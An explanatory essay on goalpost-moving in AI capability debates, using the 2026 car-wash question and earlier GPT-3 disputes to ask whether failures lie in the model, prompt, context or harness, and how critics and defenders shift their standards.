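# Goalpost-moving in debates about AI capability: is a failure due to the model, the prompt, the context or the harness?

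## What is in dispute when an AI system fails a task?

In debates about artificial intelligence, moving the goalposts means changing, after a result is in, what would count for or against a claim about what an AI system can do. Critics of AI bring the charge against people who attribute each failure to the wording of the request, the information supplied with it, or the software around the model, rather than to the model. Defenders bring it against critics who ask for a harder test each time a system passes one. Both charges are sometimes fair, and it is hard to tell when without examining how a particular failure happened.

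One small failure has been studied unusually closely. In February 2026 people began asking chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 feet away (50 or 100 metres in other versions) if they wanted to wash their car. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but many chatbots answered "walk". 柯 (2026), in *洗車場距離50公尺「開車去還走路去」？*, reported from Taiwan on 13 February that a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer, which included a warning that the car might get dirty on the way, had already spread around the world. Two days later a user of the social network Mastodon got "walk" from all four assistants he tried. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that the discussion of his post on the forum Hacker News drew 943 comments.

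IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* divides the reactions into two camps. Sceptics took the answer as proof that large language models (LLMs, the text-generating networks behind chatbots) are not very intelligent. Defenders blamed the people asking the question. "Stupid and unclear example," one wrote. *The Car Wash Test*, a newsletter essay, answers the defenders with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that a listener should assume ordinary circumstances unless someone mentions unusual ones. Here, that means assuming the car is with its owner and runs.

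Felix Wunderlich of Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one interface, put the question to 53 models. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning. On a single try, 11 chose "drive". Over ten tries each, five models were right every time, 33 were never right, and 15 fell in between. Wunderlich also had a survey firm put the same choice to 10,000 people, of whom 71.5% said "drive". He writes that 48 of the models did worse than that, but his own figures show 46. The human result gives the models' defenders some support, since more than a quarter of people also picked "walk", although they only had to choose between two buttons and had little reason to think hard.

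None of this settles whether a model that answers "drive" has taken the car into account. It might just favour driving. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, ran the controlled study that the question needed. They wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement and so reverses the right answer. In one pair a couch becomes a lamp, which a person can carry. Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be how often a model picks the demanding option (such as driving) when the requirement applies, and *p*<sub>R</sub> how often it picks the same option when the requirement is gone. Their measure, selectivity, is the difference:

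*S* = *p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>R</sub>

A model that always answers "drive" has *p*<sub>A</sub> = 1 and *p*<sub>R</sub> = 1, so it gets a perfect score on the usual test but a selectivity of zero. Claude Opus 4.6 had a *p*<sub>A</sub> of 1.00 and a *p*<sub>R</sub> of 0.18, for a selectivity of 0.82. The ten models ranged from 0.41 (Llama 4 Scout) to 0.88 (DeepSeek V4 Pro), and human raters scored 0.87. The human score is somewhat inflated because the same ratings were used to choose which questions to keep. Most models handled most hidden requirements, but they did worse on the car-wash type, where an object has to be at the destination. They picked the demanding option 73% of the time when it was right on those questions, compared with at least 92% for every other type. The average model chose driving only 46% of the time when asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new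 tyres put on a car.

The critics had therefore found a real weakness, but it was narrower than a general inability to reason about unstated facts. It is still unclear whether the weakness is in the model, the prompt, the context or the harness.

### The parts of an AI system

The *model* is the trained network with its fixed weights (the numbers set by training), apart from any software around it. It can lack the knowledge a task needs, or let that knowledge influence the answer too little. Li and colleagues got close to observing the model alone. For seven models with public weights, they measured the probabilities assigned to "walk" and "drive" instead of using written answers, and varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. If the car's presence worked as a requirement, distance would make no difference, but it made a large difference in all seven. The preference for walking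 fell with distance along much the same curve as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, except that the curve was shifted toward driving by a roughly constant amount. Six of the models favoured walking at 100 metres under every phrasing and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving throughout because its initial preference for walking was weak. In Wunderlich's test, which used a different format, the same model was right once in ten tries.

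In that measurement, the networks could not work anything out before answering. The *computation allowed for reasoning* is the amount of intermediate text a model may generate before it answers, and with too little of it a model may give an answer that a few more steps would have corrected. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, thought this explained most of the failures, which he said typically came from smaller models or ones with "thinking" switched off. The evidence is mixed. In Wunderlich's test, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was right eight times in ten and the non-reasoning version never, which supports Hay's explanation. But Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a lightweight model, was right every time, and Kimi K2 Thinking only twice. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) found that extended thinking raised GPT-5.4's score on 100 brainteasers from 70.7% to 74.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 77.3% to 80.3%. These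 gains are small, given that people often attribute such failures entirely to a lack of reasoning.

The *prompt* is the instructions and question given to the model. It can be ambiguous or steer the model toward a bad answer. Jo put the car-wash question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times under each of six conditions. The model was never right when given the bare question, but was right 17 times when also told to set out the situation, task, action and result in order. A follow-up paper, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), tested that instruction on the newer Sonnet 4.6. With the instruction in a ten-line prompt, the model was right 100 times out of 100. With it in the prompt of a real interview-coaching product, InterviewMate, which has more than 60 lines of instructions, the model was right 0 times out of 20 with one user profile and 6 out of 20 with another. Jo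 blames lines such as "Lead with specifics" for pushing the conclusion ahead of the reasoning. This is plausible, and one reply did open with "Short answer: Walk" before working out that the car had to be there, but Jo did not remove those lines to check.

*Context* is broader than the prompt and covers all the text the model can see at a given step, including documents, earlier turns of the conversation and tool results. A fact the model needs may be missing from the context, or it may be present but have no effect. In another of Jo's conditions, Sonnet 4.5 received a user profile that listed the owner as at home and the car as in the driveway. The model answered correctly 6 times out of 20.

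The *harness* is the software around the model that builds its context, gives it tools such as search or a code interpreter, carries out its actions, and decides when to retry or stop. (Many papers call it a "scaffold".) From here on, "system" means a model together with its harness. A harness can fail without the model being involved. Jo's follow-up began with such a bug in InterviewMate, which keeps stored answers to common interview questions. A faulty comparison rated "should i walk or drive" as 95% similar to "tell me about yourself" because both strings are 22 characters long, so the product could serve a stored answer without calling the model. After Jo fixed the bug, the question reached the model, and the answer was "walk".

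The *task environment* is whatever the system acts on, such as files, websites or a test machine. The car-wash question has almost none. If the task were to book the wash online, the system would fail if the booking page were down, however good the model was.

The last item is the *grader*, the person or program that decides whether a result is correct. Jo's first grading script searched replies for the words "walk" and "drive" and classed any reply containing both as ambiguous, so every condition scored 0%, including those that later scored 85% and above. Li and colleagues found a subtler fault when they used GPT-5.4 to grade questions from which they had removed a hidden requirement. When the grading notes described that requirement, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. With neutral notes it made no errors.

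### Three claims that people run together

A screenshot of a chatbot recommending a walk to the car wash can serve as evidence in at least three arguments, but its strength varies greatly among them.

"This model can do X" is a claim that under some reasonable set-up the model does X. One failure hardly touches it. Even a run of failures under one set-up may not, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 illustrates. It was among the 33 models that never answered correctly for Wunderlich, who concluded that the correct answer "isn't accessible to them". Jo got it from the same model 17 times in 20 by changing the instructions. (Later in the same post Wunderlich writes that models do not fail for lack of the capability, in a passage that recommends his company's tools for supplying context. The two statements are hard to reconcile.)

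"This product does X reliably" is a claim about how often a particular model in a particular harness succeeds when people use it. A failure counts against that claim whichever part caused it. A customer of InterviewMate has no reason to care that the fault was in a string comparison. How much a failure counts depends on the rate claimed. A product that is right 90% of the time fails one question in ten, so a screenshot of one failure is weak evidence against it. Ten failures in a row would have a one in ten billion chance if the tries were independent. A single success is equally weak evidence that a product is reliable. One of the 11 models that passed Wunderlich's first round, Perplexity's Sonar, then failed all ten repeats.

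"Models of this kind cannot do X" is the most sweeping of the three claims. A failure supports it only weakly, because many less dramatic explanations predict the same failure. A sound success by one model of the kind refutes it. Five of Wunderlich's 53 models scored ten out of ten on the car-wash question, which someone tossing a coin would do about once in a thousand attempts. This refutes the claim that LLMs cannot answer the question, but not the claim that they fail to treat a hidden requirement as binding, because a habit of answering "drive" would also score ten out of ten. The distance measurements are much better evidence on that second claim, though they cover only seven models.

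Researchers also dispute whether a failure shows what a model can do or only what it does. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, gave 12 models 1,145 requests with a hidden impossibility in each, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined in 54.8% of cases. They call this a failure of elicitation (the effort to get a model's best performance), not competence. They argue that the models had the knowledge but the framing of the request suppressed it. To support this, they asked four of the models again without the misleading framing, and more than 90% of the failures turned into correct answers. But they retested only cases where the model had noticed the impossibility in its first reply and gone along with the request anyway. It is unsurprising that a model can state what it has just stated,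 and the result leaves open what went wrong where the model's first reply showed no sign of noticing the impossibility.

### Goalpost-moving and its two forms

Reassigning a failure means attributing it to a part other than the one the claim was about. For example, someone claims that a model can handle everyday reasoning, then blames the prompt when the model fails the car-wash test by answering "walk". Raising the bar is the equivalent move for successes, as when someone claims that no LLM will pass the car-wash test and, after several do, says that the real test is a different question.

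Either move can be legitimate. Sometimes only new questions are informative. Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, said that the viral examples had stopped working because models had since learned them. A model that has memorised the answer "drive" may still tell someone to walk across the street to get new tyres. A critic who asks for a variant for that reason is being careful, but is moving the goalposts if they had said beforehand that the original question would decide the matter.

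Partway through their study, Li and colleagues loosened one of their rules for including questions by lowering the minimum score for natural wording. They based the change only on human ratings and fixed the rule before testing any model on the questions, so the change could not favour a result they had already seen.

It is sometimes correct to attribute a failure to something other than the model. InterviewMate's stored answers were a harness failure, and Jo's first round of zeros was a grading failure. Neither finding fully explained the model's errors, since it still answered "walk" once the bug was gone. Testing whether another part caused a failure requires changing that part, leaving the rest alone, and seeing whether the failure goes away. Jo's user profile comes close to testing the complaint that the question was unclear about where the car is. With the car's location supplied, Sonnet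 4.5 went from 0% to 30%, so missing information may explain part of the failure, but far from all of it.

The claim that the instructions caused a failure needs a stricter check, because an instruction can raise the score by making a model more cautious on every question. Neither Jo nor Wu and colleagues included questions where the cautious answer was wrong. Li and colleagues did, and they tried three general-purpose instructions on four models. Only one of the twelve combinations produced a statistically reliable improvement in selectivity, and it was small. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first left its accuracy unchanged where a hidden requirement applied, and made it about five percentage points more likely to act on a requirement that was not there. A defender of the model can still reply that some other prompt would work. That may be true, but no experiment can refute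 it unless the defender specifies the prompt and what result would count against it.

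## How did the blame move from the prompt to the context to the harness?

In the summer of 2020, soon after OpenAI let its first outside users try GPT-3, defenders of language models were already answering reports of failure by saying that some other prompt would work. One early user blamed prompts, short contexts and the surrounding software all at once. In the usual history, people blamed the prompt until about 2024, the context in 2025 and the harness in 2026. Those dates are roughly right for the terms "prompt engineering", "context engineering" and "harness engineering", but less accurate for the explanations themselves.

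### The argument over GPT-3

That user was Gwern Branwen, who in June 2020 began *GPT-3*, a long web page of poems, parodies and advice. His rule was that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". One good output is enough to show that the model can do a task, but a bad one may show only that the user wrote a poor prompt. Arram Sabeti wrote more bluntly, in *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*, that a failure "only proves that your prompt didn't work".

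Branwen would consider blaming the model, with an explanation such as "language models will never solve X", only after ruling out four other causes. The context window (the amount of text the model can process at once) might be too short, or the prompt might be poor. The encoding that feeds text to GPT-3 in multi-letter chunks might hide the spelling or digits it needed. Or the software that picks each next chunk, partly at random, might have picked badly. He also reported that on a parity task (deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones), GPT-3 put almost exactly equal probability on the two answers however many examples he added.

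The best-known tests on the other side came from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. Branwen's rule came first, although it answers their tests so well that it is easily mistaken for a reply. *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a thread on the forum MetaFilter, contains a copy of the rule dated 18 July, five weeks before Marcus and Davis published.

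In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis (2020) gave six examples of GPT-3 continuing a story badly. In one, someone with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis expected defenders to reword the question, so they did it themselves. They told GPT-3 that some mixtures were dangerous and others safe, then asked which kind this was, and it correctly chose "safe". They objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will work.

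That is a good objection to the claim that GPT-3 handles such questions reliably. Branwen was defending the weaker claim that it can handle them at all, so both sides could be right. But Marcus and Davis also concluded that GPT-3 had "only the dimmest sense of what those words mean", which is a claim about the model itself, and six hand-picked failures are weak evidence for it. The reworded question is also weak evidence for the defenders, because it offered two options and a random guess would have been right half the time.

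Marcus and Davis published the full list of 157 tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. Their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay ran nearly all of them under two settings. Under the first, GPT-3 always produced the most probable continuation, and under the second, the choice was partly random. For at least two of the article's six examples, GPT-3 failed under one setting and succeeded under the other. When the problem was getting a dining table into the next room, its answer under the first setting was to saw a door in half, and under the second it was to take the table apart. A story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette stayed sensible under the first setting, but under the second it changed subject to the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. The article printed the failure in both cases. Random choice, the last of Branwen's four causes,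 could explain the lemonade story but not the sawn door, because the first setting involved no randomness.

### The wrong version and the next version

The same tests also drew an early example of another common reply, that the critic had used the wrong model. OpenAI had put off Marcus and Davis's requests for access, so they first tried their questions in AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped every question the game answered sensibly, and Summers-Stay, who did have access, ran the rest on GPT-3 itself. Branwen objected that AI Dungeon was a poor stand-in. Its developers had trained the model further on adventure stories and limited its input to about the last 1,000 tokens (a token is a chunk of text, often a word or part of one). The game also used the older GPT-2 to answer a user's first custom prompt. A MetaFilter user had already warned in July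 that the free version ran on a much less capable model.

Branwen was right about AI Dungeon, but this does not excuse the failures in the article, which came from GPT-3. It does undermine the count, because the list leaves out the questions that AI Dungeon passed. Marcus and Davis judged 71 of the 157 continuations reasonable, 70 unreasonable and 16 flawed, but nobody can calculate from these figures how often GPT-3 fails. They acknowledged this and called the numbers "essentially meaningless".

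This reply is one of the easiest to check, because anyone with access can put the same question to the version the defender names. The difficulty in 2020 was getting access. A critic has some reason to feel that the test is unfair when people tell him to use the proper model but know that the company will not let him.

"The next model will fix it" is a different kind of reply, because it accepts that the present model is at fault. In January 2020, Marcus published a set of GPT-2's failures and argued that it had no more common sense than ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes rerunning his examples on GPT-3, which handled all of them well. The poster concluded that Marcus was wrong. GPT-3's success does not show that he was wrong about GPT-2, but it does count against any broader claim that a larger network of the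 same kind would keep making the same mistakes.

Scott Alexander, in *My Bet*, described this as a cycle. Someone, "usually Gary Marcus", shows that a new AI fails at trivial tasks and argues that those tasks need true intelligence. Months or years later a bigger model does them, and the critics find slightly harder ones. The blogger Nostalgebraist was less sure that the cycle would continue. *larger language models may disappoint you* pointed out that the usual argument for expecting another jump in intelligence rested entirely on one earlier jump, from GPT-2 to GPT-3. That was a fair point given the evidence at the time, but later releases have kept solving old examples, as Marina Danilevsky of IBM observed of the viral questions that preceded the car wash question.

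### Step-by-step prompting

Single examples could not show whether a better prompt brought out an ability or just moved the errors elsewhere. Davis tested one proposed fix, a prompt meant to make GPT-3 answer "Yo be real" to nonsensical questions. He added three worked examples and the option of answering "I don't know". GPT-3 then answered "Yo be real" to three meaningful questions and declined to answer at least five that he considered quite easy.

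Larger tests of prompting came in 2022. According to *Engineering Rigor Doesn't Disappear — It Relocates*, a blog history of the three stages, Wei and colleagues at Google reported in January that getting the company's large model PaLM to write out its reasoning raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 17.9% to 58.1%. Four months later, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) tested a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" before each answer, with nothing else changed, raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. The gains on PaLM were similar in size. The blog history credits the sentence to Wei and colleagues, but Kojima's abstract presents it as that paper's own method, which needs no hand-written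 examples.

Adding the sentence did not change the model's weights, so the earlier low scores, including the 17.7%, understated its ability at arithmetic. The sentence removed about three quarters of the errors on MultiArith but only about a third of those on GSM8K, where the model still got most of the problems wrong.

It is also debatable whether the fault the sentence corrected was in the prompt. Branwen had noted in 2020 that GPT-3 could solve a maths problem it otherwise failed if the user recast it as a dialogue that worked through the steps. He attributed this to the limited amount of calculation the network does for each token. A problem with many dependent steps may need more calculation than one token allows, and writing out the steps spreads the work over more tokens. If he was right, the sentence worked mainly by increasing the computation available before the answer, and a longer,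 vaguer prompt with the same effect might have done as well.

### Context engineering

By 2025 many developers were using models as agents that act over many steps, such as reading and editing the files of a software project. Their failures often looked different from GPT-3's. *Engineering Rigor Doesn't Disappear* describes a typical case in which a coding agent keeps writing functions that the project already has. The team adds "reuse existing code" to the agent's instructions, but nothing changes because the file with those functions is not in the context, and rewording the instructions would not add it.

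This work became known as "context engineering". On 19 June 2025 Tobi Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, posted that he much preferred this term to "prompt engineering". He defined context engineering as the art of "providing all the context for the task to be plausibly solvable". His wording suggests that he was choosing between two existing names, so he seems to have popularised the term rather than coined it, although people often date it to his post. About a week later Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described the work as filling the context window "with just the right information for the next step". He added that this was one small part of a "thick layer" of new software around the models, which is close to what people later meant by the harness.

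Both men were describing a skill and offered no measurements, and the evidence that it mattered came mainly from developers' experience. Jo's later car-wash test was a small controlled example. With the model held constant, adding a user profile that gave the car's location improved the answers, but most were still wrong. Experiments on how models use long contexts provide broader evidence, and they also show that adding text can make answers worse.

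### Harness engineering

The earliest dated use of "harness engineering" in the accounts considered here is in *My AI Adoption Journey*, a post of 5 February 2026 by Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the infrastructure tools Vagrant and Terraform. He used the term for the practice of changing an agent's set-up whenever it makes a mistake, so that it never makes that mistake again. Perkins, in *Harnessing AI for Production*, quotes him as saying that he did not know whether the industry had an accepted term for this, and that he had "grown to" using this one.

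Six days later, OpenAI published its own account, *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), which described a team that had spent five months building a software product. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote all of the code, about a million lines, under the direction of three engineers at first and later seven. The team estimated that this took a tenth of the time that writing it by hand would have. Early progress was slow, Lopopolo wrote, "not because Codex was incapable, but because the environment was underspecified". When Codex failed, the engineers identified what tool, test or document it lacked and had Codex build it. They also replaced one huge instruction file with a map of about 100 lines showing the agent where to look.

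Lopopolo's sentence about Codex is one of the plainest examples of shifting blame for a failure from the model to the harness, but the post offers little evidence that could test the claim. Nobody ran the same model on the same work without the new tools. Lopopolo names GPT-5 as the starting model but does not say whether the team used it for all five months, so a better model might explain some of the improvement. In *Harness Engineering*, a response written within a week, Böckeler (2026) noted that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. She also found no account of how the team checked that the product did what it should. Lopopolo cautioned against assuming that the results would carry over to other projects without similar investment.

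Böckeler also doubted that the term came from OpenAI's post. She found "harness" only once in its text outside the title, and suggested that the title might have been an afterthought prompted by Hashimoto. That one use is in the phrase "evaluation harnesses", meaning software for running tests, in a list of things the agents produced. Osmani (2026), in *Agent Harness Engineering*, says that Viv Trivedy coined the term. But Osmani does not date Trivedy's first use, and opens with a definition that matches Hashimoto's almost word for word without naming him. Hashimoto has the better claim on the dated evidence, though two people may well have arrived at such an obvious phrase separately.

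More strikingly, Osmani reports that Trivedy's team moved a coding agent from the top 30 to the top 5 on Terminal Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, by changing only the harness and keeping the same model. However, a rank also depends on the other entries, and Osmani gives no scores. Gains of this kind predate the name. In a March 2024 talk, the computer scientist Andrew Ng reported that GPT-3.5 beat the newer GPT-4 on some benchmarks when software let GPT-3.5 work in several steps while GPT-4 had to answer directly.

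Osmani presents harness engineering as a rejection of "wait for the next version". He quotes the company HumanLayer: "it's not a model problem. It's a configuration problem." This conflicts with the older reply that the next model will fix the failure, which places the fault in the model. A defender who switches between these replies to suit each failure has no settled view of what is wrong. But some people who talk about harnesses aren't defending the model. Perkins recommends working on harnesses because he thinks models' ability to support programming has reached "a bit of a plateau".

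### DeLong's criticism

The economist Brad DeLong sees the whole sequence as a series of promises, each made after the last had fallen short. *My Notes on the Progression from Context to Prompt to Harness engineering* (DeLong, 9 June 2026) sums up the latest stage as "this time! for sure!" He writes that vendors promised context windows of a million tokens and autonomous agents, but users got "context rot" (worse answers as the context fills up), errors that are easy to miss, and ten-step workflows that succeed perhaps a third of the time. Each step may still be fairly reliable, since ten independent steps that each succeed 90% of the time would all succeed about 35% of the time, but that doesn't help a user who needs the whole workflow to finish.

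DeLong puts context engineering before prompt engineering, the reverse of the usual order. He traces the practice to when a model could take in only 4,096 tokens and users had to ration every example and earlier turn, though he admits that nobody called it context engineering then. In his account, people turned to prompt engineering later, after context windows had grown and the results of filling them had been disappointing. His point about the early limits is a useful correction and agrees with Branwen's complaint about short contexts in 2020. But his account of prompt engineering does not fit the dates, because Branwen was writing about "prompt programming" in 2020 and Kojima's paper came out six months before ChatGPT, when windows were still small.

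His evidence for context rot is also informal. He relies on a reader's rule of thumb that models "get dumb" at about 100,000 tokens or half the advertised window, and the reader adds that he "can't be bothered testing" exactly where. But DeLong's main complaint is that people announced each fix as the thing that would make the models dependable and none did, which does not depend on that threshold.

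Advocates of harnesses tell much the same story. *Engineering Rigor Doesn't Disappear* argues that the real reason for each new stage was that the previous one failed to deliver on its promises. But it draws the opposite conclusion, that careful engineering has moved from the prompt to the context and then to the harness. DeLong accepts that surrounding software can make a model useful. He calls his own chatbot, which answers questions from a database he has checked by hand, successful and does not want a smarter model for it. But he rejects the idea that such successes reveal a capable mind underneath. He thinks of the model as a component whose output a harness has to check and fix.

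The best reply to DeLong is that these changes improved results on fixed models. Kojima's experiment is the strongest evidence, because it changed one sentence and kept the same weights and problems. Jo's user profile is a similar but very small test of context. For the harness, the evidence is Trivedy's climb up the leaderboard, which Osmani reports second-hand, and OpenAI's project has no comparison. The reply is therefore well supported for prompts but, in the accounts that introduced the later terms, rather poorly supported for context and harness. Even for prompts, it answers only part of the criticism. A gain from a new prompt shows that the old one was limiting the model's performance, but it doesn't explain the 59% of GSM8K problems that Kojima's model still got wrong.

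### Wrong diagnosis or later repair

The order in which people blamed the prompt, the context and the harness doesn't show whether the earlier diagnoses were right. If people blamed the prompt in 2022 and the harness in 2026, the fault may have been somewhere other than the prompt all along. Or the prompt may have been at fault in 2022, and developers fixed that problem and then ran into another.

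Osmani gives an example of harness code that made up for a fault in a model until a later model largely removed the fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared its context limit, and he had written code to work around this. Claude Opus 4.6 largely stopped doing it, so the code became useless. Step-by-step prompting may also have made up for a fault in the model. Many current models write out intermediate steps without being told to, so developers have trained into the model what users once had to put in the prompt. In 2022, someone who blamed the prompt and someone who said the model should not have needed the extra sentence were describing the same gap.

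A repair may also fix only the questions that were tested. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes retesting GPT-3 on questions it had earlier answered with nonsense. Asked about a supposed correlation involving the word "great" in Donald Trump's tweets, it had once rambled about the prices of corn and krill. In March 2022 it answered every time, in identical words, that there was no known reason for the correlation. The post raises the possibility that OpenAI had patched the embarrassing answers. General improvement would produce the same reply, and so would settings that remove randomness, which would also explain the identical wording. New questions of the same kind could distinguish a patch from a general improvement, but finding out whether the 2020 model had been at fault would require running the 2020 weights again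 with a different prompt or harness. Marcus and Davis published their prompts and settings in full, so at least the questions are still available.

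## Do critics of AI move the goalposts as well?

Defenders of AI were already complaining about critics' shifting standards around 1970, when the computer scientist Larry Tesler put the complaint into a sentence that others named Tesler's Theorem. People usually quote it as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", but in his *CV* Tesler gives his original words as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He was describing people who define humanity partly by its intelligence, and so have to find another name for anything a machine can do.

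### The AI effect

Researchers call this habit the AI effect. *The AI effect today* (Krašovec, 2025) quotes the historian Pamela McCorduck, who noticed that each time someone got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics replied "but that's not thinking". Krašovec adds that critics never deny that a task needs intelligence until a machine has done it. He thinks they do this because people experience their own intelligence as self-awareness, so admitting that a machine is intelligent would seem to mean admitting that it is aware. He may be right about some critics' motives, but that doesn't make their arguments wrong.

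A 2025 opinion piece in Mind Matters makes one such argument about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Kasparov had to use his general intelligence to learn chess, whereas engineers built Deep Blue to play it. Chess skill had seemed a good sign of intelligence because people who have it can learn many other things too, but Deep Blue showed that a machine could have the skill without that wider ability. Krašovec partly agrees, since he also says that early programs that followed preset rules were not intelligent. He objects to critics who dismiss systems that learn, such as the Go program AlphaGo. The Deep Blue argument is weaker against those systems, and weaker still against a language model that nobody built for one particular task.

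A critic who predicted before 1997 that only a generally intelligent machine could win at chess was free to change their mind after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. But they should have acknowledged that their prediction had failed.

### The Turing test

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could pass as human in a text conversation. Johnson, writing for the University of California San Diego, reports that in a study there in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the actual humans. Few critics took this as proof of general intelligence. They can reply that passing is necessary but not sufficient, because some machines that are not intelligent might also pass. Adding a second test therefore does not withdraw the first.

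Some critics said beforehand that passing the Turing test would not prove intelligence. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin repeats an objection that he says people have made from the beginning. A large enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible conversation, would pass the test without being intelligent. No such table could fit in the visible universe, but Maudlin uses it only to argue that the right output does not guarantee intelligence.

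The reply has a limit, though. Let *H* be the hypothesis that a system is generally intelligent. By the rules of probability,

*P*(*H*) = *P*(*H* | pass) × *P*(pass) + *P*(*H* | fail) × *P*(fail)

The critic's initial probability is thus an average of the two they would hold after a pass or a failure. If a failure would lower it, a pass has to raise it. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is intelligent, and believes that an intelligent system would certainly pass. If they think half of unintelligent systems would pass too, a pass should raise their estimate to about 18%. If they think 95% would, it should raise it only to about 10.5%. A critic can therefore give a pass little weight only if they think the test is easy to pass without intelligence, in which case they should have expected machines to pass it. Someone who cited chatbots' failures at the Turing test as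 important evidence, and then called a pass meaningless, has moved the goalposts.

### The exchange over Marcus's examples

Gary Marcus has faced the charge of moving the goalposts since before GPT-style language models existed. Chopra (2014), in *Artificial intelligence and real understanding*, complained that critics like Marcus always name some further ability as the mark of "really real" AI. At the time, that ability was reading a newspaper as well as a person can.

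Scott Alexander made this charge and tested it in *My Bet* by giving an improved version of GPT-3 the prompts that Marcus had published as failures of earlier models. It got five to seven of nine GPT-2 prompts right, depending on how strictly he marked, and scored 4.5 out of 6 on the GPT-3 prompts. Where the model still went wrong, Alexander usually blamed the question. For example, it continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", and he pointed out that Americans do not tell each other they are fluent in English. When he reworded the sentence to be about the person's most likely first language, the model wrote "English".

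The next day, Marcus answered in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that the examples stood for classes of problem. He and Ernest Davis had sorted the examples in 2020 into biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, tracking objects and people, and non sequiturs. A model could pass particular examples without solving any of these classes. "The overall goalposts have remained the same," he wrote, because he and Davis had set them out in a 2019 book.

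Davis and Marcus then reran the whole set. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) reports 50% successes on 80 tests, compared with 45% on 157 tests in 2020. Some answers had got worse. When asked how many frogs are on a log if there are six, two leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in the rerun. Alexander could not have found this, because he had retested only failures. His method also exaggerates improvement whenever answers are partly random, since even an unchanged model would get some of its old failures right on a second try.

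Their own comparison is weak too. With samples this small, a rise of five percentage points could easily be due to chance. They also marked the replies themselves, and they marked strictly. For example, they failed a reply about soup served without a spoon because it suggested asking for a fork, though they called the rest of it fine.

Marcus offered Alexander a bet that he and Davis would find "lots of examples" of failed reasoning within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4. Alexander declined in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he also expected them to find many, so the bet could not have settled their disagreement.

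*GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a forum post, reports that GPT-4, released in March 2023, correctly answered all 15 of the examples in Alexander's article, though most of the nine from the GPT-2 list were no longer much of a challenge. A commenter suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on the examples. The poster reworded a couple of them and GPT-4 did just as well, which is weak evidence against memorisation. Another commenter pointed out that the examples had been published with wrong answers, so reading them would not obviously teach a model the right ones.

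Marcus did not change his mind. In a post that Communications of the ACM republished, he wrote that GPT-4 was not "qualitatively better, only quantitatively better" and had not solved the core problems of truthfulness and reliability.

He had prepared this answer in advance. He named the classes in 2020, and in 2022, before GPT-4 was released, he said that fixing individual examples would not fix the classes. So he did not change his claim after the result. But the classes are too vague to check. Nobody can list every problem in "physical reasoning", and he never gave an error rate below which he would call the problem solved. He even allowed that it might take three paragraphs to break GPT-4 where one had broken GPT-3, so even a large improvement would not count against his claim. A commenter on the GPT-4 post asked for the obvious remedy, a benchmark that models keep failing. Someone should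 be able to build one if a class of problems is going to stay hard. Li and colleagues' paired questions about hidden requirements show how to define such a class well, because they come with written rules for what belongs in it.

Marcus and Alexander also disagreed about what the failures were supposed to show. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus objected that Alexander had wrongly attributed the word "prove" to him. His 2020 conclusion was indeed milder, that GPT-2's failures were a sign that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. Alexander conceded that Marcus might be right that some kind of intelligence is missing, since a version of the chatbot ELIZA that no longer said hello in mid-conversation would still be stupid. The part of the charge that seems right to me is his argument that, if something is missing, none of Marcus's examples had identified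 it, because the next model corrected each of them.

The same argument recurred in early 2025. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* describes how Marcus asked the free version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4o, for a table of every US state and got one with several missing. The post reports that o1, a reasoning model that cost $20 a month, listed all 50 when given the request. This result refutes a claim that AI could not do the task at the time, but not a complaint about the free product.

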